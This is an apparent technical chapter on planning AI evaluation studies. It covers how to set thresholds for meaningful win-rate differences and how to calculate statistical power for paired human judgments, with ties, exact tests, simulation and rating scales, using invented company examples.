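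Selective reporting distorts published results further. A developer whose new method loses to the old one can keep training without reporting the loss, so the public sees the win rates of the methods that worked. Even a complete record of past differences wouldn't show which differences are worth having. If OpenAI gained 23 points, a gain of 10 could still have been worthwhile. For this reason, Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against deriving a smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) from earlier effects.

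Earlier results are still useful for checking whether a difference large enough to matter is plausible. If the company's costs were so high that only a net win rate of 50 points would justify switching, and comparable changes had never produced more than 25, it could skip the study and keep its baseline.

### Conventional labels and available budgets

Researchers who have no better basis for choosing a threshold often use conventional labels. In psychology, a standardised difference of 0.2 is "small", 0.5 is "medium" and 0.8 is "large". The labels are convenient, but Riesthuis and Cribbie object that they ignore context, since a small effect can be important in one field and trivial in another. The labels also make the threshold depend on the raters. A standardised paired difference of 0.2 equals 0.2 points on the five-point scale with the company's original raters but 0.29 points with the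 hurried ones, so the candidate would have to improve more to reach the threshold if the company used the hurried raters.

Using a round number of rating points as the threshold is a similar convention. Jisun treats one point on a 1-to-7 scale as practically significant. That is at least easy to understand, but one point would be a smaller improvement on a 1-to-10 scale.

Budgets can also determine the threshold. *SFT-TA* (2025), which tested AI systems that identify themes in text, had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of outputs. A power analysis indicated that 100 pairs could detect win rates about 20 points above chance, so the researchers required a win rate above 70% to claim a reliable gain over the human baseline. With 400 pairs, the same reasoning would have lowered the threshold to about 60%, even though the themes would have been equally useful.

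Lakens defends a version of this approach in a blog post. If researchers plan for 90% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, they need 86 people in each of two groups, and no observed difference below 0.30 will be significant. He argues that readers can assume the researchers don't care about anything smaller unless they say otherwise. Several commenters replied that 0.30 is an observed difference, whereas a smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) should be a true one. A study has only about 50% power when the true difference equals the smallest significant estimate, so these researchers would miss their SESOI about half the time. Lakens answered that psychologists almost never specify a SESOI and that his method gives them a starting point.

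The commenters have the better argument for planning a new study. Lakens's method is more useful for evaluating a published one, because it exposes a mismatch between the differences the researchers claim to care about and the differences they could have detected. A team with a small budget can report both the smallest difference that matters and the smallest it can detect. If a 10-point difference would matter but the budget allows the team to detect only differences of 20 points or more, readers should know that, and the threshold can stay at 10.

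### A threshold for the invented example

The company uses its cost estimates to set a threshold of 10 points. To check this against what users notice, it looks at four earlier releases, where it had asked users a month later whether the assistant had become noticeably better. It had also asked this once when the assistant hadn't changed. All the figures are invented.

| Net win rate over the previous release | Users who called the assistant noticeably better |
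|---|---|
| No change | 7% |
| 4 points | 9% |
| 9 points | 16% |
| 15 points | 30% |
| 22 points | 47% |

The company decides that a release is noticeable if 30% of users say so, which puts the threshold at 15 points. If it had required 16%, the threshold would have been 9 points. Using an anchor still requires a judgment, but the judgment is about users instead of win rates, which may make it easier.

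The two methods disagree about true differences between 10 and 15 points. At 12 points, switching pays for itself, but fewer than 30% of users would notice. Which method to trust depends on why a preferred answer is worth 10 cents. If it's because impressed customers renew their subscriptions, improvements that few people notice won't earn much, and the cost calculation overstates the benefit. If it's because users get what they need without asking again, the cost calculation holds even when they don't notice the improvement.

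The company believes most of the value comes from avoided follow-up questions, so it sets the SESOI at a net win rate of 10 points. This is also the more cautious choice for planning, since a study that can detect 10 points can detect 15. It costs more, however, because the required number of judgments grows with the inverse square of the difference. Planning for 10 points takes about 2.25 times as many judgments as planning for 15.

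Planning a study around a threshold doesn't guarantee a clear answer, as *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* points out. If the threshold and the true difference are both 10 points, the study will probably show that the candidate is better than the baseline. But the confidence interval will usually include values on both sides of 10, so it will still be unclear whether the improvement is large enough.

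### Separate thresholds for helpfulness and safety

Riesthuis and Cribbie found studies that used a single unexplained threshold for as many as 30 tests, and they recommend choosing a separate threshold for each hypothesis. An evaluation of an alignment method would therefore need at least one threshold for helpfulness and one for safety.

The 10-point threshold would be too large for safety. If a tenth of the company's 2 million monthly requests are sensitive, a rise of one percentage point in unsafe answers to them means 2,000 more unsafe answers a month. The company might decide to accept a rise of at most half a point, or 1,000 answers. It also wants evidence that the improvement in helpfulness is worth paying for, whereas for safety it may be satisfied with evidence that the candidate is not appreciably worse, which calls for a non-inferiority test.

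With separate thresholds for helpfulness and safety, pleasant answers to ordinary requests can't offset dangerous ones. In principle, the company could instead put a price on unsafe answers and add them to the cost formula. A 10-point gain in helpfulness is worth €20,000 a month at 10 cents per preferred answer, so 1,000 more unsafe answers a month would cancel it out if each did €20 of damage. But much of that damage could fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and the company has an incentive to underestimate it.

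The planned study has far too few sensitive prompts to test the safety threshold. With only 60, one additional unsafe answer raises the unsafe rate by 1.7 points, more than three times the permitted rise. The company needs a separate and much larger set of sensitive prompts, because adding raters per prompt wouldn't solve this problem.

### Small gains over many releases

A serious objection to any threshold of 10 points is that small gains add up. Suppose each of ten successive releases has a net win rate of 2 points over the one before, with ties counted as half a win. Each gain is worth about 7 Elo points. If the gains add on the Elo scale, the tenth release is about 70 Elo points ahead of the original system and has a net win rate of about 20 points against it. A company that rejected each release for falling short of 10 points would have given up a total improvement about twice that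 size.

The cost formula partly answers this objection, because changes that cost little to release have low thresholds. A change that adds nothing to running costs and takes only €20,000 to test and release breaks even at about 0.8 points. But small differences are harder to detect, and a 2-point difference takes 25 times as many judgments as a 10-point one. A company that ships every candidate with a positive estimate will ship some that are worse than its current system.

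The company can avoid both problems by combining several changes and comparing the combined system with last year's release. The 10-point threshold then applies to the whole year's improvement. But the company won't know which changes helped, and one harmful change could go unnoticed among nine good ones.

Small losses add up across releases. If each of ten releases raises the rate of unsafe answers to sensitive requests by half a point, every release stays within the company's limit, but the tenth gives 10,000 more unsafe answers a month than the original system. Safety comparisons therefore need a fixed reference system as well as the previous release.

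### Why a pilot study cannot set the threshold

Many researchers run a small pilot, estimate the difference and calculate how many judgments they would need to detect a difference of that size. Lee recommends a version of this rule. The researcher collects 30 to 100 decisive judgments, calculates the preference margin $\hat\delta$, and plans for

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\hat\delta^2}$$

decisive judgments, which gives 90% power at the 5% significance level. In Lee's example, a candidate wins 56% of 50 judgments. The margin is 0.06, and the rule gives about 731 judgments.

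The formula gives the right sample size if the true win rate is 56%, but 50 judgments are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the formula gives 67 judgments. The interval also includes 50%, where no sample is large enough because there is no difference to detect, and lower win rates, where the baseline is better. The pilot is therefore compatible with almost any required sample size from about 67 upwards.

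Suppose the true win rate is 56%. In about a quarter of pilots with 50 judgments, the candidate would win half or fewer, and the team might stop there. In about one in six, it would win 64% or more, and under the rule, the main study would then need at most 134 judgments. With 134 judgments, the main study would have about 28% power instead of the intended 90%.

Adjusting the pilot estimate cautiously doesn't fix the method. Safeguard power, one proposal that Lakens describes, means planning for the lower limit of a 60% confidence interval around the pilot estimate. In Lee's example that limit is just under 50.1%, and the formula gives a sample size of more than three million judgments.

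The problem gets worse when researchers continue only if the pilot suggests a feasible sample size (Albers and Lakens, 2018, cited in Lakens). Feasible sample sizes come from large effect estimates, which are more likely to be too large, so the follow-up studies have less power than planned. Journals that favour significant results cause the same problem. In one of Lakens's examples, the published effect implies a sample of 17 people per condition, but correcting it on the assumption that only significant results were published raises this to 73.

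Jisun's experiments show how much early estimates can shrink. Jisun altered a language model's internal activity to try to change how empathetic its answers were, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 7. One effect fell from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50, and was no longer statistically significant. Another shrank from −0.53 with 15 prompts to −0.40 with 50. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a study planned around the 1.38 estimate would have been about five times too small to detect an effect of 0.62, if the scores varied equally. An AI judged these answers, but estimates from eight prompts would also be vulnerable to chance with human raters.

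Even a perfect pilot couldn't determine the smallest difference that matters, because it only measures the difference between the two systems. If the true decisive win rate were 51%, a study sized by Lee's rule would need 26,300 judgments to confirm a difference that may not matter to anyone. If the true rate were 75%, it would need only 42, too few to provide much information about differences near the threshold. Lee comes close to this point when he calls a pilot underpowered if the margin it can detect is larger than the effect size of interest, but that comparison requires having already chosen the effect size.

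The company should still run a pilot. It can show whether raters understand the instructions, how long a judgment takes and how often they declare ties, all of which affect the cost of the study. The threshold should stay at 10 points whatever the pilot's win rate is.

### How researchers justify their thresholds

Riesthuis and Cribbie examined 42 psychology articles that tested whether an effect was larger than some minimum. The articles contained 60 distinct thresholds. The researchers gave no justification for 29% of these, and based 25% on the sizes of earlier effects, 20% on research aimed at finding the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), and 10% on conventional benchmarks. Only one threshold came from a panel of experts. The researchers set 73% of the thresholds before the study and 10% afterwards, and the timing of the rest was unclear. The same article describes a review of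 equivalence tests, which are used to show that a difference is too small to matter. Researchers justified their margin in only 23 of the 122 studies reviewed.

These figures probably make research in general look better than it is, because they come from studies whose method required a threshold. Comparisons of AI systems usually test only whether the difference is zero, which doesn't require a threshold. A brief search of AI preprints found no published threshold for human preference between two AI systems, though a wider search might. The nearest case is the 70% in *SFT-TA*, but it applied to an AI judge and was derived from the number of pairs.

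*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code changes submitted by AI agents and by people, follows better practice. Its plan set a threshold for each test in advance and converted it to percentage points. One threshold was an odds ratio of 1.15, and smaller effects would change the share the researchers were measuring by less than one point. The conversion is essential because the same odds ratio would move a decisive win rate from 50% to about 53.5%. Another threshold was less well justified, because the researchers based it on an effect they had estimated in an earlier round with a different outcome measure.

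Another option is to ask experts, although they may not agree. *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest in false memory* presented memory researchers with hypothetical and published studies and found no clear consensus. Some were willing to accept any statistically significant difference, which in effect lets the sample size set the threshold. In a later study, *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials designed to help them choose a threshold, and most could then name one. Even when experts can each name a threshold, though, their answers may still differ widely.

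The people affected by a decision may be better judges of which differences matter than the people who study it. *Through the Lens of Legal Professionals* surveyed 97 lawyers and judges in the Netherlands and Belgium about eyewitness scenarios to find out which effects would matter in court. An AI developer could survey its customers in the same way, and safety specialists for sensitive requests. It could show them what a net win rate of 5, 10 or 20 points looks like in 50 pairs of answers, and ask which would justify a slower or more expensive assistant.

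## Power when raters choose between two answers

The company needs enough judgments to distinguish a true net win rate of 10 points from chance. The calculation is simplest without ties, so they are added later. It also assumes that the judgments are independent, as if each came from a different prompt and a different rater.

### From the standard error to the sample size

If the two systems are equally good, each decisive judgment is a coin flip. The candidate's share of $n$ flips has a standard error of

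$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. With 100 judgments, that means about 60% or more, or 40% or less.

A candidate with a true win rate of 60% would pass that test only about half the time, because its observed rate is as likely to fall below 60% as above it. For 80% power, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The preference margin $\delta$ (the decisive win rate minus one half) must therefore equal $1.96 + 0.84$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

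$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2}.$$

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which gives the constant 2.63 in Lee's rule for pilots. The table shows how many independent decisive judgments are needed at 5% two-sided significance.

| Decisive win rate | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 56.25% | 502 | 672 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
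| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the sample needed for the same power, because the standard error must also halve and it shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Detecting a 55% win rate therefore takes 785 judgments, compared with 196 for a 60% win rate. Raising the power from 80% to 90% has a much smaller effect, requiring about a third more judgments whatever the win rate.

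In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI judges favour medical answers written by their own model. They calculated that detecting a win rate of 65% with 90% power takes about 114 observations, close to the 117 in the table. The simple formula always uses the standard error for a win rate of 50%, but at 65% the standard error is about 5% smaller. The arcsine formula, a common alternative that allows for this, gives 113.2, which rounds up to 114, so the researchers probably used it. The two formulas agree more closely as the win rate approaches 50%, where studies need the most judgments.

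The number of judgments needed also depends on the significance level. At the 5% level, a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 21% fewer judgments than a two-sided test, but it can't establish that the candidate is worse. If the company tested six groups separately and divided the 5% among the tests to limit false alarms (a Bonferroni correction), each test would need about 54% more judgments for the same power.

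### How ties change the total

To include ties, score each judgment as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is the net win rate $D$. If the systems are equally good and a share $t$ of judgments are ties, the variance of a single score is $1-t$, because only decisive judgments differ from zero. The standard error of the average over $N$ judgments is then $\sqrt{(1-t)/N}$, and the same reasoning as before gives, for 80% power,

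$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(1-t)}{D^2}.$$

For 90% power, 10.51 replaces 7.85. The company needs 628 independent judgments for 80% power and 841 for 90%, given its 10-point threshold and 20% ties. About 502 of the 628 would be decisive, which matches the 56.25% row in the table above.

Whether ties raise or lower the total depends on which measure stays the same as they become more common.

| Share of ties | Total judgments if the decisive win rate is 60% | Total judgments if the net win rate is 10 points |
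|---|---|---|
| 0% | 196 | 785 |
| 20% | 245 | 628 |
| 50% | 392 | 392 |
| 80% | 981 | 157 |

In the middle column, the company always needs about 196 decisive judgments, and it has to collect more in total when many are ties. In the last column, a constant net win rate implies a more lopsided split among the decisive judgments. With no ties, a 10-point lead is 55 wins against 45 losses per hundred judgments. With 80% ties, it is 15 wins against 5 losses, which is much harder to explain by chance. (At that point only about 31 judgments are decisive, so the formula is rough.)

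Card and colleagues give an example of the second effect. They compare two text classifiers, and the items that both get right or both get wrong correspond to ties. If the classifiers agree on 90% of items and one is 2 percentage points more accurate, the simulation gives nearly 80% power with 2,000 items, and the formula gives 1,962. If the classifiers agree on 97.5% of items and the accuracy gap is still 2 points, 500 items are enough, and the formula gives 490.

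Ties can greatly increase the number of judgments needed to compare safety. At the 94.6% tie rate for safety in *PRIMEAPE*, a study needs about 3,600 judgments for 80% power to detect a decisive win rate of 60%, which corresponds to a net win rate of only about 1 percentage point.

Nietert and Dooley (2011), in *The power of the sign test given uncertainty*, advise planners of clinical trials to consider how likely ties are when they estimate power. The cautious assumption about ties depends on which measure the threshold uses. The company's threshold is for the net win rate, so it should plan for the lowest plausible tie rate. If ties fell from 20% to 10%, it would need 706 judgments instead of 628. If its threshold were a decisive win rate of 56.25%, it should plan for the highest plausible tie rate, since 40% ties would raise the total to 837.

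The same arithmetic helps in deciding whether to offer raters a tie option. If raters who declare ties would choose at random when forced to pick a winner, their choices would cancel out on average and leave the net win rate at 10 points. But the random choices would add noise, so the study would need 785 judgments instead of 628. Forced choices may also carry some information. In the NVIDIA annotations, many pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a winner. If raters who would have declared a tie chose the candidate more than about 53% of the time when forced, removing the tie option would increase power. The company would then be measuring slight leanings as well as clear preferences, so it would need to reconsider its 10-point threshold.

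### Whether dropping ties is the best case

Lee discards ties and calls this a best-case analysis. He argues that including ties in the model can only reduce the information per judgment, so it cannot make a difference easier to detect. This is true of the judgments that remain, because a decisive judgment gives more information about which system is better than an average judgment does. But the company has also paid for the ties, and deleting them doesn't make the other judgments more informative.

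Without the 360 ties in the invented results, the candidate leads by 6.25 points with a standard error of 1.32, which is 4.74 standard errors. With the ties kept as zeros, its net win rate is 10 points with a standard error of 2.11, which is again 4.74. The two calculations always agree, because both reduce to

$$z = \frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}.$$

Keeping ties reduces power if an analyst counts each one as half a win but uses the standard error of a coin flip. The candidate's 5-point lead then has a standard error of 1.18 points, which puts it 4.24 standard errors above zero. That standard error is too large because a fifth of the scores are exactly one half, so the scores vary less than coin flips.

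This seems to explain much of the penalty that Lee attributes to ties. Counting them as half-votes lowers his 10th-percentile margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points, and he reports that this raises the required number of judgments from 186 to 300, though his formula gives 149 and 239. If both margins belonged to the same pair of models, the pair would have about 21% ties, so getting 149 decisive judgments would take about 188 in total. With the correct standard error, the half-vote method also needs about 188. Most of the apparent penalty comes from comparing a number of decisive judgments with a total, and from using too large a standard error for the total.

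Lee's claim is correct for planning if the decisive win rate is fixed, because ties can then only raise the total above the tie-free number. If the net win rate is fixed instead, assuming no ties gives the largest total, 785 judgments when 628 would be enough.

Ties are also informative about how large a difference is. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, tested whether people prefer a language model's ordinary answers to answers that carry a hidden statistical watermark. Three annotators compared each of 6,000 pairs, and a majority vote produced 643 wins for the watermarked answers, 620 losses and 4,737 ties. (If the three annotators all disagreed, the team recorded a tie.)

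Excluding ties, the watermarked answers won 50.9% of the time (95% confidence interval about 48% to 54%). With ties included, the net win rate was 0.4 points (interval about −0.8 to 1.5). If the same 643 wins and 620 losses had come from a study with no ties, that interval would have run from about −3.7 to 7.3. The ties don't help to show which version people prefer, but they are strong evidence that people seldom prefer either, which is what the team wanted to establish.

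### Exact tests, approximations and a test that keeps ties

The formulas above rely on the normal approximation, which treats the observed win rate as following a bell curve. The exact sign test instead uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Like those formulas, it ignores ties. Its name comes from labelling each win a plus and each loss a minus.

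*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares versions of this test for medical studies that record an outcome twice for the same patients. The test compares the number of patients who changed in one direction with the number who changed in the other, so the same arithmetic applies to wins and losses. In one example with 161 cancer patients, 16 responded to treatment only after additional therapy and 6 had responded only before it. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test gives 0.053, so the result is significant at the 5% level under the first test but not the second.

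The exact test is stricter than the normal approximation because the number of wins has to be a whole number. With 87 decisive judgments, counting 53 wins as significant would produce false alarms 5.4% of the time, so the exact test requires 54, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The normal approximation requires only 53. The table shows how this difference affects power at the sample sizes that the formula gives for 80% power.

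| Decisive win rate | Decisive judgments | Power, normal approximation | Power, exact sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 80% | 79% |
| 55% | 785 | 81% | 79% |
| 60% | 196 | 81% | 77% |
| 65% | 87 | 82% | 75% |

The exact test's power also changes in jumps as the number of judgments grows. With 90 decisive judgments instead of 87, its false-alarm rate is 4.6% and its power to detect a win rate of 65% rises to 81%. Anyone planning a small study with this test should therefore calculate the power for several nearby sample sizes.

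The mid-p test is a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, which gives 0.035 for the cancer patients. Fagerland and colleagues tried the tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, though this isn't guaranteed. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, a study needed an average of 42 pairs with the normal approximation, 43 with the mid-p test and 49 with the exact test. The researchers advise against reporting the exact sign test. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.

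Fagerland and colleagues, however, fixed the total number of pairs and let the number of ties vary. If a study collects exactly 87 decisive judgments, 53 wins is also significant under the mid-p test, and the test's false-alarm rate is 5.4%. Most comparisons with a tie option resemble their scenarios, since the number of decisive judgments isn't known in advance.

Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, argue that the sign test wastes information by ignoring ties. Their test treats wins, losses and ties as three outcomes. It estimates the tie rate from the data and checks whether wins minus losses, $W-L$, is larger than chance would produce at that rate. In simulations with 10 comparisons, where the true shares were 40% wins, 10% losses and 50% ties, the trinomial test detected the difference 31% of the time and the sign test 19%.

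The trinomial test's large apparent gain seems to come from a less strict cutoff rather than from information in the ties. Both tests were one-sided with a nominal level of 5%, but when the systems were equal and half the comparisons were ties, the sign test gave a false alarm in 1.3% of simulations and the trinomial test in 3.3%. The tests disagree only when there are six wins, one loss and three ties, or four wins, no losses and six ties. In both cases the sign test's one-sided p-value is 6.25%, just over the limit. A one-sided mid-p test, which ignores ties, would also call both results significant.

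Bian and colleagues also prove that their test is at least as powerful as the sign test in large samples, but only under a condition that holds when the sign test's power is below one half. The proof therefore doesn't cover a study planned for 80% power.

Earlier theoretical work also doesn't show that analysts should keep ties. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, reported that Joseph Putter's one-sided test, which takes ties into account, is the most powerful in large samples. As Bian and colleagues write it, Putter's statistic is $(W-L)/\sqrt{W+L}$, the same number an analyst gets after deleting the ties. Irle and Klosener (1980), in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, corrected Krauth's result and showed that for certain hypotheses no sign test is the most powerful against every alternative.

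With 1,440 decisive judgments, the company will almost always reach the same conclusion whichever of these tests it uses. With fewer than about 100, the mid-p test is a good default, and the exact test is better if a false alarm would be especially harmful. With very few, the choice of test makes little difference. If the raters declared ties on safety as often as in *PRIMEAPE*, about 10 of the company's 180 judgments on sensitive prompts would be decisive. The candidate would then need to win at least nine of those 10 for a significant two-sided result under the exact test, the mid-p test or the normal approximation.

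All of these tests assume independent observations. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, proves that the sign test remains unbiased when independent observations follow different distributions, but gives a counterexample in which correlated observations make it reject too often. This is a concern for a study with three judgments per prompt and 60 per rater, because judgments that share a prompt or a rater may be correlated.

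### Estimating power by simulation

A formula covers only the test and the data it was derived for. Card and colleagues recommend a general method that works for almost any design, which is to simulate the study many times and count how often it succeeds. It has five steps:

1. Choose the statistical test that the real study will use. This comes first because it determines how detailed the simulated data must be.
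2. Assume a true effect and any other quantities needed to generate data, such as the tie rate.
3. Choose a sample size and generate an artificial dataset from these assumptions.
4. Run the planned test on the dataset, and record whether the result is significant and has the same sign as the assumed effect.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps thousands of times. The share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction is the estimated power.

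Checking the sign matters mainly for studies with low power. If the true difference is tiny, a noticeable share of the significant results will favour the wrong system, and those results shouldn't count as successes.

For side-by-side choices with ties, the assumed net win rate and tie rate determine the probabilities of a win and a loss. The simulation then takes only a few lines:

```
N = 628          # judgments
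t = 0.20         # share of ties
D = 0.10         # true net win rate (must not be zero)
R = 10000        # simulated studies

p_win  = (1 - t + D) / 2
p_loss = (1 - t - D) / 2
successes = 0

repeat R times:
    draw wins, losses, ties from Multinomial(N; p_win, p_loss, t)
    if wins + losses = 0:
        p_value = 1
    else:
        p_value = two-sided exact sign test(wins, losses)
    if p_value <= 0.05 and sign(wins - losses) = sign(D):
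        successes = successes + 1

power = successes / R
```

With these values, a win has a probability of 45% and a loss 35%. The simulated power should be about 79%, slightly below the formula's 80% because the code uses the exact test. Chance error in the simulated power is about 0.8 percentage points either way with 10,000 repetitions and about 2.5 points with 1,000.

Simulations can show when a formula overestimates power. In an example from Card and colleagues, two text classifiers agree on 90% of items and differ in accuracy by 2 points. With 500 items, the simulated power is about 25%, while the normal approximation gives 29%. Only about 50 of the items are decisive, and with so few the exact sign test would have about 25% power.

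The method's main advantage is that the company can make the artificial data as realistic as it likes. It could give ordinary and sensitive prompts different win rates, or let some raters declare ties more often than others, and then run the same test. The result is still only as accurate as the assumptions behind the data, including any assumption that the judgments are independent.

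## Power when raters score each answer

Planning a study with paired ratings uses the same calculation as before, but with a different variance. In a side-by-side choice, the shares of wins, losses and ties determine the variance. Scores can be bunched together or spread out, so the company has to estimate their variance from a pilot or earlier ratings. The calculation again assumes independent judgments, one per prompt, and so ignores variation between raters.

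### The variance of a difference

For a given prompt, let $c$ be the distance of the candidate's score from the candidate's average, and $b$ the same for the baseline. The difference between the scores then lies $c-b$ from the average difference, and squaring this gives $c^2+b^2-2cb$. Averaged over all prompts, the three terms become the two variances and twice the covariance:

$$\sigma_D^2=\sigma_C^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_C\sigma_B.$$

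The covariance is positive when both systems tend to score well on the same prompts. To detect a true mean difference of $\Delta$ points with 80% power at the 5% level, the company needs

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

prompts. As an invented example, suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 for each system and a correlation of 0.4. The variance of the difference is $1+1-0.8=1.2$, and detecting 0.1 points takes about 942 prompts. If the systems answered separate sets of prompts, the variance would be 2 and the company would need about 1,570 prompts for each system.

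| Correlation between the systems' scores | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 1,256 |
| 0.4 | 942 |
| 0.6 | 628 |
| 0.8 | 314 |

Overestimating the correlation leaves the study with too little power. If the company plans for 0.6 and the true correlation is 0.4, its 628 prompts give about 63% power. The company also has to use the pairing in its analysis, because even with 942 shared prompts, a test that treats the scores as two unrelated groups has only about 61% power.

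### Several answers to each prompt

The variance of the difference has two sources. Some prompts suit one system better than the other, and each system's answer to the same prompt varies from one attempt to the next. Miller separates these sources in a sample-size formula for paired evaluations:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\left(\omega^2+v_C/K_C+v_B/K_B\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

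Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two systems' expected scores. A system's expected score on a prompt is the average over all the answers it might give. $v_C$ and $v_B$ are the variances of each system's scores over repeated answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts, and $K_C$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers sampled per prompt. With one answer each, the three terms in brackets add to $\sigma_D^2$. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks the last two terms but leaves $\omega^2$ unchanged.

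Miller's example is an automatically scored test with 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. These figures use Miller's paired variance of 1/9, which is an arithmetic error and should be 1/12. The corrected values are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, and unlimited answers per question would lower the smallest detectable difference only to 5.7 points.

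Extra answers cost little when a computer scores them, but the company pays for every human rating. Rating ten answers to each of 198 questions takes 1,980 scores per system. Using those scores on 1,980 different questions instead would lower the detectable difference to about 4.1 points, so repeated answers are mainly useful when suitable questions are scarce. The analyst should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error, because scores for the same question are not independent.

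Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, removing the randomness turns every probability into 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one random answer per question. A study with one answer per question would therefore be no more precise, and the company would be testing a setting its users don't have.

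### Pass or fail verdicts

Raters can also give each answer a simple pass or fail. Suppose they mark answers to sensitive prompts as safe or unsafe, with these invented results:

| | Baseline safe | Baseline unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate safe | 85% | 5% |
| Candidate unsafe | 2% | 8% |

The candidate is safe on 90% of prompts and the baseline on 87%. The 93% of prompts with matching verdicts don't show which system is safer, so McNemar's test uses only the other 7%. This is the sign test again, with prompts that only the candidate passes as wins, prompts that only the baseline passes as losses, and matching verdicts as ties. Detecting the 3-point difference with 80% power takes about $7.85\times0.07/0.03^2\approx611$ prompts. Only about 43 of them would have different verdicts, with an expected split of 31 to 12. The company still has to collect the rest, and without them it couldn't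 report the difference as 3 points in 100. With separate prompts for each system, it would need about 1,770 per system.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined an easy mistake in planning such studies: taking the sample size from a formula for unpaired percentages and multiplying it by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing. When the two systems are close, this gives about half the correct sample size.

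The algebra shows why. Let both pass rates be close to $p$. A single pass/fail score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the variance of the paired difference is

$$p(1-p)+p(1-p)-2\rho\,p(1-p)=2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p).$$

The shortcut uses $(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)$, which includes the variance of only one system. In Kotawala's worked example, the pass rates are 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. The correct sample size is 1,028 prompts, but the shortcut gives 515. A study with 515 prompts has about 51% power instead of the intended 80%. The same error with the five-point ratings would give 471 prompts instead of 942.

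A planner can check which variances a calculator's formula includes by entering 65% and 60%. If it returns about 736 per group, the formula includes only one system's variance, and multiplying by $1-\rho$ gives the wrong answer. If it returns about 1,471, the formula includes both variances, and multiplying gives 1,030, which is close enough.

Kotawala's data come from automatic benchmarks, where a computer marks each answer right or wrong. Across 40 comparisons of five models on four tests, the shortcut gave sample sizes that were 49% to 56% of the correct ones. The algebra also applies to pass/fail verdicts from people. Kotawala doesn't claim to show that published studies make this mistake.

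Kotawala also calculated how many questions each benchmark would need to detect its observed gaps with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 had too few questions, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none of the 23 with gaps above 5 points. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, still had too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. This standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. A barely significant result therefore comes from a test with about half the required number of questions.

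Kotawala reports that a paired calculation needs a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. This saving isn't an advantage over Miller's formula, which Kotawala describes as unpaired but which already accounts for pairing by subtracting the covariance.

### When the steps on the scale are uneven

The step from a score of 3 to a 4 may not be worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. Averages treat all steps as equal, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) warns that they can therefore rank the wrong system higher. Suppose the candidate scores 5 on 90% of prompts and 1 on the rest, where its answers are dangerous. The baseline scores 4 on half the prompts and 5 on the rest. The candidate has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.5. But if the company values a 5 at ten units, a 4 at nine and a 1 at zero, the candidate's answers are worth 9.0 units on average and the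 baseline's 9.5.

Many researchers rescale each rater's scores to a common average and spread. This corrects for lenient or cautious raters, but it doesn't make uneven steps between scores equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one gave a justification.

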